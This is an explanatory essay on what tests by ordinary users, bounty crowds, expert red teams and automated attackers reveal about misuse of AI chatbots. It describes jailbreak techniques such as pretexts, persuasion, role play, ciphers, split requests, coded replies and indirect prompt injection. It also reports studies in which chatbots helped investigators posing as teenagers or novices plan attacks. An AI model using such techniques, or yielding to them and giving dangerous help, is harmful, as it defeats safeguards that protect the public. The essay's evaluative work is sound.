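# Ordinary users and expert red teams as evidence about real-world misuse of AI

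## What a safeguard test measures and who does the testing

Companies that offer AI systems to the public try to prevent misuse, which is a person's use of an AI system to cause harm. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse. Preventing misuse is difficult because much useful knowledge can also be used to cause harm. For example, a model that finds faults in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test safeguards by attacking them or inviting others to do so, then publish results such as the number of hours spent or the share of attempts that got through.

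Some testers are members of the public who have never tried to get round a chatbot's rules, some do it for a living, and some are programs. Almost none of them intend harm. A published result therefore leaves open what one kind of tester's success or failure shows about the people who will try to misuse the system.

### From a harmful request to an answer

If someone asks a chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the first obstacle is the model's own training. Developers train language models to decline certain kinds of request, and this trained refusal is often the only safeguard a user encounters.

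Developers can also add monitoring models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer might use them. A classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, checks the request before it reaches the main model. If the request passes, the main model writes a reply, and another classifier checks the request and reply together. Either classifier can block the exchange and log it. A system can also send a blocked request to a different model. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests on some topics instead. A tester who gets an answer from such a system still has to find out which model wrote it.

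Account bans work more slowly because they respond to a person's record, not a single message. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Staff review the worst cases and report the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. The developer also retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours against newly discovered attacks. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, sorts such measures by purpose. System safeguards stop a person with access from eliciting harmful behaviour, access safeguards deny that person access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time.

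No layer is reliable alone. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* uses a common comparison from the International AI Safety Report, in which the layers are stacked slices of Swiss cheese and an attack gets through only where their holes line up. Open-weight systems, whose internal parameters anyone can download, lose most of these layers. Whoever runs such a model can switch off the monitoring, and no company can ban them. Cheap, basic techniques also remove the trained refusals, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

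Developers could make every layer stricter, but more harmless requests would then go unanswered. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with no added defence declined 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With a guard model, 26 went unanswered, and with an extra instruction that primed the model to refuse, 39 did.

Companies change this setting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately tuned the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier that cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic also releases the same model in two forms with different safeguards, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude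 Mythos 5.1. A test result therefore applies to one configuration on one date, not to the model in general.

### What counts as breaking it

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, describes some general types. For instance, an attacker may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or approach a forbidden subject through a series of small, innocent-looking steps. According to the briefing, no current generative AI system is immune.

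Whether a trick counts as a jailbreak can matter a good deal. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 was released, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Separately, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of the Amazon report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It classed the jailbreaks reported up to that point as "minor", meaning that they elicited behaviour in the safety margin, or sometimes in ambiguous territory, but not the core behaviour that the classifiers exist to block. Anthropic has an obvious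 interest in that classification, but outsiders with access to the same models can repeat the comparison behind it.

A narrow harmful jailbreak, which opens up a specific dangerous behaviour, is more serious than a minor jailbreak. A universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same system, is more serious still. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a person can reuse throughout a long harmful project.

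"Universal jailbreak" has no standard definition. Clymer and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that turns any question into one that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the term to any jailbreak that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. An attack that worked on 80% of biology requests and nothing else would be universal under the leaderboard's definition but not under Clymer and colleagues', so a count of universal jailbreaks needs to come with its definition.

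The attack success rate is the share of attacks judged successful, so it depends on the tester and the judge as well as the safeguards. If a tester sends 50 forbidden requests and a judge accepts 10 of the replies as real answers, the rate is 20%. With the same safeguards, the rate will probably rise if the tester can rephrase each request ten times, and it will fall if the judge is stricter.

Any such number also depends on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, time, money and access they have. A lock that stops an opportunist trying door handles, for example, may not delay a professional with tools and time. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues has an unusually specific threat model. Their attacker is a lone novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

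Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI system than with other tools, such as a search engine. Researchers usually measure it on stand-in tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions to people without biology training. Some could use AI models, while others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI models. Their headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so "four times as accurate" slightly overstates the difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison in a physical laboratory.

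The baseline for measuring uplift changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same output would provide no uplift today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### The testers

An ordinary user is a person with no training in attacking AI systems. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in the UK in mid-2024, and more than a quarter reported having tried to get output that the chatbot had refused. These users cited entertainment, curiosity about the limits and wanting the information about equally often. The survey relied on self-reports and did not establish how many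 attempts succeeded.

"Novice" can mean inexperienced in the harmful field or inexperienced with language models. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores these two kinds of expertise separately. The participants studied by Zhang and colleagues were novices in biology, but some had experience of prompt engineering, and they included expert red teamers, so not all of them were ordinary users for the purposes of a safeguard test.

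Crowd testers attack a system through open competitions, public bounties or paid piecework. The UK AI Security Institute has run such a competition with Gray Swan AI, and Anthropic takes reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. An expert red team is a group of specialists who attack a system as a skilled adversary would. The institute has one, and Davies describes two years of such work with most of the leading AI companies.

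An automated attack is software, often itself a language model, that writes and refines attacks. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions, then had them plan and hold whole conversations with nine target models without further supervision. They conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and open to non-experts. Human expertise can still help, however. On the two susceptible models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random one.

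A fifth source of evidence is recorded misuse, which is not a test. It consists of seized or exposed logs, company reports and court cases that show what real offenders did with AI. An early example is the first known arrest over misuse of ChatGPT, for creating fake news. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) took the idea for its laboratory task from that arrest. Such records capture real intent, which every test lacks, but they cover only the people whom somebody noticed.

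The table gives typical conditions for each group; individual studies depart from them.

| | Skill at attacking AI | Motive | Time | Access | Exposure to bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Little; some copy tricks from others | Curiosity, fun, wanting the answer; a fee in a study | Minutes to hours | The public product, or a study's copy of it | Full at home, often none in a study |
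| Crowd testers | Very mixed | Prizes, reputation | Hours to weeks, as they choose | Whatever the organiser opens | Often waived |
| Expert red teams | High | Pay, professional duty | Hours to months | The public product, sometimes with early access or inside information | Often waived, or counted as lost time |
| Automated attacks | Depends on the software and on who guides it | That of the person running it | Machine time, within a budget | Usually a programming interface | High on a live service, none on a private copy |
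| Real offenders (recorded misuse) | From none to professional | Money, ideology, malice | An evening to many months | Public products, open-weight models | Full, though some open new accounts |

An effective safeguard can keep a product out of a study's results. *MasterKey* (2023), an early study of automated jailbreaks, left out the Chinese chatbot Ernie partly because it suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts, which made extensive trials infeasible. Clymer and colleagues propose letting the red team continue after an offence that would have led to a ban and adding a penalty to its recorded time. A separate team would measure how long a banned user needs to regain access.

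### Seven hours and one in ten

Experts might break a chatbot's safeguards in seven hours, which is about how long the UK AI Security Institute needed for one well-defended system. A tenth of untrained people might break the same chatbot's safeguards in an afternoon, though that figure is invented. The experts' time measures how long it takes to discover a method that works. It doesn't measure what share of people could succeed, and everyone else may need only minutes once someone posts the method online. The one-in-ten figure measures how common success is among a certain sort of person, with certain requests and a certain amount of time. The people who succeeded may all have asked about a lightly guarded subject, and they might all have failed with the requests the experts worked on. Both findings can be true of the same system, and nobody could calculate either from the other.

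This is why people can agree on the results and still disagree about which deserve the most weight. Advocates of testing with ordinary users argue that most people who ask for something harmful have no special skill, so untrained testers resemble them best. Those who favour open competitions and paid crowds expect a large, varied group with money at stake to find attacks that no small team would think of. Supporters of expert red teams focus on the worst attacker, because one capable person may be enough to cause harm and others can copy the method. Those who prefer automated attacks value the ability to run many attempts repeatedly, and they point out that offenders can use the same software. People who study recorded misuse would rather start with what offenders have actually done.

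These views differ on three points. The first is who the attacker is, since a bored teenager, a fraudster and a patient specialist call for different tests. The second is whether an answer amounts to help. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that, in its own measurements, a model's compliance does not establish that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it. The third is how test figures apply to a deployed system, where people share methods, developers patch them, and a banned user may or may not come back.

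## The case for testing with ordinary users

One reason to test with untrained people is that a popular chatbot has millions of users, and hardly any of them have studied how to attack a language model. Most of those who want something harmful will ask for it in ordinary words. If the model declines, they will rephrase the request, offer an excuse or give up. As an invented example, suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, asks for help with a violent crime. If ordinary wording gets past the safeguards 5% of the time, 500 of those people get an answer without knowing any special method. An attack known only to a dozen specialists lets far fewer people through until somebody publishes it.

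Weakness to ordinary wording is also hard to fix. When a specialist reports a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the model and its classifiers against that method. If a model complies with anyone who sounds sincere, the developer has no single method to block, because people sound sincere in different ways. The people it helps may include some acting on impulse, who would never search a forum for a jailbreak or keep trying for seven hours.

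Supporters can add that experts make poor stand-ins for ordinary users because they know too much. An expert who knows that a chatbot refuses direct requests for ransomware may not bother to test one, and so may not notice if the chatbot no longer refuses.

If this argument is right, untrained people should often get past safeguards on serious requests, using methods they come up with themselves. The evidence for that is patchy. The experiments with real untrained people used 2023 models and fairly mild requests. The recent tests with dangerous requests used investigators who pretended to be ordinary users, and it is debatable how ordinarily they behaved.

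### Ninety-two people and a fake news story

*Don't Listen To Me* reports an early test with real people. The researchers recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth and gave each a $15 gift card. All had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two-thirds were between 18 and 25. Participants rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called the 46 who chose 5 or less "novices" and the other 46 "experts", although few of the experts rated themselves 8 or higher. These experts felt fairly well informed about jailbreaking, but that is much less expertise than a professional red team has.

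Every participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, and half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write them. Each attempt had to stand alone, so nobody could get the model to comply gradually over a long conversation. Human annotators scored the replies from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer).

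Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake news story, compared with 11 of the experts. This supports the claim that experts skip the obvious test. However, all of these direct requests failed, even with GPT-3.5. Nearly half of the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those attempts failed too.

Novices succeeded at jailbreaking once they began inventing pretexts. Without having seen any examples, some came up with the same kinds of pretext already circulating online. Their versions were more varied than those of the experts, who tended to reuse familiar wording. Some novices also presented the fake story as a way of keeping somebody safe, a type of pretext new to the researchers, who had collected 448 jailbreaks from forums and websites. Everyone who tried this approach got at least one detailed answer.

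The paper's abstract states that users often succeeded regardless of their expertise. The results support the claim about frequency better than the claim about expertise. Experts were more likely to get detailed answers and to succeed several times, while some novices got only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, but a study of 92 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

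Fake news was also relatively easy to get. In a separate part of the study, the researchers tried their collected jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 with six kinds of forbidden request. Requests for misinformation succeeded most often, at 31% to 40% depending on the type of jailbreak, compared with 17% to 27% for harmful instructions and 4% to 16% for sexually explicit content. The participants would therefore probably have had less success with a request for, say, bomb-making instructions than they had with fake news. The measured success rates are all generous, because the researchers counted any reply short of an outright refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing useful.

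The researchers also gave 766 of the participants' failed attempts to a language model, which rewrote each one up to 100 times. It turned 729 of them into successful jailbreaks, so a novice with such a tool would not have needed much ingenuity. The 37 that never worked were short, plain requests.

These success rates are now out of date. GPT-4 already resisted the collected jailbreaks better than the other two models, and developers have since added monitoring models and retrained their systems against known attacks. The participants' behaviour may be less dated. Most novices asked plainly and, when the model refused, made up a reason why it should help. Nothing about newer models would stop people from doing the same.

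### Finding bias without technical skill

The second study with real users was Bias-a-thon, a three-week contest that researchers at Penn State University ran in autumn 2023. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) describes how 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts that drew biased output from an AI tool of their choice. Most chose ChatGPT. The four winners received between $250 and $1,000. The prizes technically made the entrants crowd testers, but the organisers wanted to learn how people without much technical background look for bias.

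A screenshot of one biased answer might be a fluke, so the researchers checked whether the prompts produced biased answers again. They dropped nine prompts, mostly for low quality, and ran the other 66 on nine models at ten settings of randomness. Some prompts made the model choose between two options, such as whether a doctor or a nurse had arrived late. For these, the researchers calculated a polarisation score by taking the difference between how often the model chose each option. A model that picks one option 70% of the time and the other 30% scores 0.4. Other prompts asked for a story or a description, and the researchers used a language model to judge whether the result contained the bias.

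By this method, 53 of the 66 prompts, or 80%, were reproducible. But the test was easy to pass, because a prompt needed only a polarisation score above 0.4 on one of the nine models, or a single biased story from any model. Nine models at ten settings give at least 90 stories per prompt, so even if 1% of a prompt's stories were biased, it would pass about 60% of the time. The 80% figure therefore shows that most of the biases could appear again, but not that a user would see them often.

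The contest can't show that ordinary people are as effective as experts, because no experts took part. Guo and colleagues interviewed nine of the entrants, identified seven strategies and compared these with strategies described in published research. Four of the seven also appear in the expert literature, including role play and claiming a research purpose. The other three relied on the entrants' own knowledge, for instance of a religion they had studied or of groups that rarely appear in books and films. None of the seven matched the experts' more technical methods, such as using software to search for strings of text that disrupt a model. The study compares only kinds of strategy and gives no success rates for experts and non-experts on the same task.

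At least five of the nine entrants interviewed worked or studied in fields such as computer science, informatics or cybersecurity, so not all entrants were laypeople.

Finding bias also differs from getting help with a weapon or a crime. The model has no reason to refuse an innocent request for ten love stories. The bias lies in what the model leaves out, which the user can see at once. Someone who wants to build a weapon has to get past a refusal and then judge whether the answer is correct, which a novice often can't do. The contest is good evidence that people with varied lives notice faults a technical team might not look for, but very weak evidence about whether they could defeat a safeguard against violence. One interviewee did report, however, that claiming a scholarly purpose got problematic content past the model's filters.

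### Everyday persuasion, written by researchers

Novices who make up excuses are using a skill that almost everyone has. *Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, measured how much such persuasion helps. It tested seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, including authority, in which the speaker invokes somebody important, and commitment, in which the speaker first gets agreement to something small. For each principle, the researchers wrote messages that used it and matching control messages that did not.

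Each message asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The researchers sent each message 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. The model complied with 33% of the control messages and 72% of the persuasive ones. Commitment had the largest effect. Asking a harmless chemistry question first raised compliance with the drug request from less than 1% to 100%.

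No ordinary user took part in the 28,000 conversations. The researchers, who knew the theory and included a leading authority on persuasion, scripted every message. The experiment therefore shows how much a technique affects a model when someone applies it well, but not how often an untrained person would think of that technique or apply it as well. The requests were also mild, since an insult that the user has asked for hurts nobody and the drug was a common local anaesthetic. A pilot test on the larger GPT-4o found weaker effects.

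Even so, the Wharton experiment fills a gap in the earlier study. The novices in *Don't Listen To Me* used social pretexts without being told to, and the Wharton results show that similar social pressure can greatly change a model's answer. Neither study tested a dangerous request to a well-defended system.

### Investigators posing as teenagers

Journalists and campaigners have tested more dangerous requests by posing as ordinary users. Late in 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online harm, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots. Their researchers pretended to be 13-year-olds in 18 scenarios involving violence, such as school shootings and political assassinations. The conversations started with signs of distress, moved on to past attacks and ended with questions about targets and weapons.

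The results, which the Center published in *Killer Apps* (2026), varied greatly between chatbots. Eight of the ten usually gave some help, including Perplexity, which helped in every case, and Meta AI, which helped in 97% of cases. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI regularly refused, Claude 68% of the time and My AI 54%. OpenAI called the method flawed and misleading, and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards since the test.

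The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as help. A map of a public building is harmless to give to most people who ask for one, and anyone can find it elsewhere. A scoring system that counts the map as help will produce a high failure rate even if the chatbot never explains how to make or use a weapon. But these requests came from a supposed child who had just shown an interest in killing people. A shop assistant who overheard that conversation would not answer the question about the building. The test is stronger evidence that many chatbots failed to connect a user's messages than that they gave information an attacker would otherwise lack.

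This test comes closer than most to misuse by ordinary users. The questions were simple, the conversations were short, and the testers needed no technical tricks. But adults wrote the scenarios to find out where the chatbots would fail. That does not easily explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude, because all ten chatbots were tested on the same scenarios. The gap suggests that a company can do much better with the same kind of user.

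### The GAO's covert test

Congress's audit office, GAO, went further and tried to obtain complete attack plans. It ran its test in spring 2026 without telling the companies, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, and published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO picked the four most-used chatbots in April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. In one, the attacker wants to build a bomb that will cause mass casualties, and in the other, to cause economic harm by damaging the electrical grid. Investigators ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

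In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes the procedure. The investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with free versions and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Their first messages came from material published by the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic researchers. All four chatbots withstood these prewritten messages. The investigators then improvised, adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply. They had agreed to stop when a platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any.

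The safeguards on all four platforms failed in less than 12 hours. Every platform suggested a method of attack and specific targets, and three also suggested when to strike. GAO attributes the result to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" but does not describe them.

The failure of the prewritten messages is a sign of how much chatbots have changed. When *Don't Listen To Me* tested its collected jailbreaks on three models, between 20% and 29% of the replies were something other than a refusal, depending on the type of jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different messages and requests, but it is consistent with developers having trained their models against published attacks. What still worked in 2026 was improvised persuasion, which is closer to what the novices did than to copying from a forum.

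GAO also checked the plans, which most such tests don't do. Brinsa reports that the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They located and photographed materials the chatbots had suggested, found out whether buying them would alert the authorities, and visited some of the proposed sites. They built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO found that a person could probably carry out plans made with this information. This is a weaker claim than saying an attack would succeed, since the police might intervene or something else might go wrong.

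Each platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) points out that one company locked the investigators out only after they had what they wanted. Parts of some chat histories disappeared the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or a fault had removed them. A late suspension does little against somebody who can get the answers they need in one afternoon, though it might still interrupt somebody who needs months of help.

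Whether the safeguards mostly worked depends on whether one judges single responses or whole conversations. Brinsa notes that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is less than 1%. GAO judged whole conversations, and by that measure all four platforms failed. Kevin Walsh, who directs the office's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described a similar disagreement in an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). One company had told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something safer.

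If OpenAI's count is about right, only a few replies were clear failures. Either those few were enough for a plan, or the investigators assembled much of it from replies that looked harmless individually. In both cases, a low failure rate per response offers little reassurance, because an attacker keeps the useful answers and ignores the refusals. OpenAI also graded the replies against its own rules and has an interest in a lenient count.

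### How ordinary the investigators were

Senator Hassan drew a broad conclusion from the test, telling reporters that a terrorist can log on to an AI platform and leave with a concrete plan for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. The false identities encourage this reading because they make it seem that people with limited knowledge of AI obtained the plans.

However, the identities only affected what the companies could see. The testers knew common ways around safeguards and used them. They had access to published test material and changed their approach after a refusal. They were also paid to continue for up to 24 working hours, with no fear of arrest. They had little in common with a person who gives up after one refusal. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

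The investigators may still have had little advantage over a determined amateur. They used the public products and only had to pay for a subscription. The published attacks, which a more studious attacker might have tried, did not work. The investigators succeeded by adapting to the chatbot's replies, which untrained people can also do to some extent, as the novices showed when they invented pretexts for GPT-3.5. Grosse and Ebert's survey of UK users suggests that people commonly try again after a refusal, but it doesn't show how many would keep trying for hours.

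GAO's attacker can fairly be described as a patient person with moderate skill, little money and no special access. That makes the result strong evidence that non-specialists could get dangerous help from leading chatbots in spring 2026. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could, because one success per platform shows that the safeguards could be bypassed but doesn't give an estimate of the share of people who would find a way to do it.

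The most obvious way to get such an estimate is to recruit untrained people, give them the same scenarios and time limit, and record how many succeed and when the others give up. But few ethics boards would let researchers ask members of the public to collect bombing plans, which is one reason the studies with real novices used fake news and bias instead. The tests therefore tend to have either realistic users or realistically dangerous requests, but not both. *Don't Listen To Me* had real novices make a mild request, while GAO tested dangerous requests and checked the answers, but used testers who only looked like novices.

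### What the companies replied

The companies accepted that people can extract dangerous information from their products but disputed what the test proved. Their strongest objection, as Raw Story relays it from the broadcaster MS NOW, is that GAO had no control group. Without a second team working on the same scenarios with only a search engine, nobody can say how much the chatbots helped.

This objection is correct about uplift. Much of what the chatbots supplied, such as the dates of public events and the locations of large buildings, is easy to find. Choosing a suitable target and fitting the pieces into a schedule may be harder, and a chatbot can do that for someone who would struggle alone. GAO's experts could confirm that the information was good enough to use, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Controlled trials with novices make that comparison directly.

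The missing control group matters much less for judging whether the safeguards held. All four chatbots refused to help at first, so their developers evidently meant them to refuse such requests. The investigators then got the help anyway, which means the safeguards failed even if a search engine would have been just as useful.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected to GAO's use of a paid account in the United States. The company said such an account carries a "lower risk profile" and falls under different moderation rules. This may well explain part of Grok's result, but it also points to a weakness, since an attacker can buy a subscription as easily as an investigator can. If a company treats paying users as less risky, testing with a paid account is a reasonable way to evaluate that decision.

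Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, according to FedScoop. The test's design does rule out ranking them, because each platform faced only one of the two scenarios, only once, and the investigators improvised most of what they wrote. A platform whose safeguards failed sooner might have had the easier scenario or the luckier investigator. Anthropic also told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. In this test, one person could find a gap in the layers within two working days on all four platforms.

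All four companies said that they had improved their products since the spring. That is plausible, and it would mean that GAO's findings describe systems that have since changed. But this is the companies' own account, and the covert test was valuable partly because it did not rely on what companies said. Brinsa argues that promises are no substitute for running the test again. A repeat with the same scenarios and time limit would show whether an investigator now needs 12 hours, 24 hours or longer. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans to devote one of its first hearings to the risks of AI, which will be an opportunity to ask for a repeat.

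## The case for open competitions and paid crowds

GAO's investigators could only try what one team thought of. A competition lets hundreds or thousands of people with different jobs, languages and hobbies test a system, and supporters of crowd testing expect that variety to expose failures a small team would miss.

Supporters of open competitions also expect a large crowd to contain a few people who are exceptionally good at breaking safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 500 could break a certain chatbot's safeguards within a week. The chance of including at least one such person would be about 2% in a random group of ten and about 98% in a random group of 2,000. A company doesn't choose its testers at random, but it can only recruit talent it can recognise. Jailbreaking has no degrees or licences, and the best person may have no connection with the security industry.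 With a contest, the company doesn't need to identify that person in advance.

A product on the open internet faces a crowd too, and its safeguards have to withstand everyone who tries.

### From piecework to public contests

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early large test of this kind. Crowd workers paid by the piece wrote 38,961 attacks on language models of three sizes and four types, an average of more than 3,000 for each combination. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger models were harder to attack. For the other three types, including one that was only instructed to behave well, size made no difference. A few specialists could hardly have written enough attacks to show this pattern across twelve models. The harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical content, which a layperson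 can often recognise.

In 2023 the method moved to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where visitors attacked chatbots in a public exercise called the Generative Red Team challenge. The convention's AI Village held the challenge for the third time in 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the DEF CON events and two later competitions together produced millions of hostile exchanges. Most of these probably came from online contests, since one alone accounts for 1.8 million attempts.

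### Anthropic's invited bounty

Anthropic later used a crowd to test one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checks requests, and the other checks replies and can cut them off midway. To train them, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it.

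The company recruited through HackerOne and invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. The invitees included university professors, professional red teamers and motivated newcomers. The researchers counted about 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Entrants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a description of how the defence worked. They had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on replies from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as those replies. Entrants earned more for each additional question answered, up to $15,000 per report. For most of the programme, they also learned which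 of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

According to *Constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the results, the test lasted two months and participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in that time. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. No report contained answers to more than five questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give, and the most successful entrant got only six questions answered in that much detail across all their reports.

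One report that seemed to answer everything relied on a fault in the installation, which let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged the reply. The researchers don't count this as a failure of the classifier, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. A varied crowd is also well placed to stumble on this kind of fault.

The main weakness of the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot, a rate too high for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers. A version guarding against chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the bounty entrants had not attacked that version.

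### A week open to the public

Anthropic put a demonstration of the classifiers online for outsiders to attack from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. It had eight questions, arranged as levels. The top reward was $20,000, according to a forum post, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*.

The defence held for five days. An unofficial summary with the same title as the announcement, *constitutional classifiers*, reports that 339 active entrants interacted with the system more than 300,000 times. Four people passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included ciphers and role play.

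The two results are compatible even if the crowds and the defences were equally strong, so they don't show that open entry made the difference. When none of 183 people succeeds, the true success rate among similar people could still be as high as about 1.6%. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%. If that were the true rate, more than half of all crowds of 183 would find none. A bounty that ends with no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the crowd is very large or very good.

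### Later versions of the defence

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by bounty entrants on four versions of the defence. In the older design, the second classifier saw only the reply. Attackers exploited this by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. They also split a forbidden request into pieces and scattered them through a long, harmless text. The newer designs use a classifier that reads the reply together with the request.

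The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. The last column shows how many jailbreaks did this for all eight questions.

| Version of the defence | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
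| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the first prototype. The improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the oldest version's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would yield between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The true uncertainty is greater because one person may send thousands of related attempts.

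The count of zero for the third version also depends on who tested it. Expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Competitions to hijack agents

Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute have drawn larger crowds to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the agent acted as a medical clerk, and entrants tried to make it reveal another patient's records. Entrants succeeded more than 62,000 times across the contest, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

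Only some of this evidence concerns misuse as a safeguard tester would understand it. In a direct attack, the person typing to the agent is the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent's user may be the victim. Direct attacks, which are the relevant kind for a user who wants to misuse the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks.

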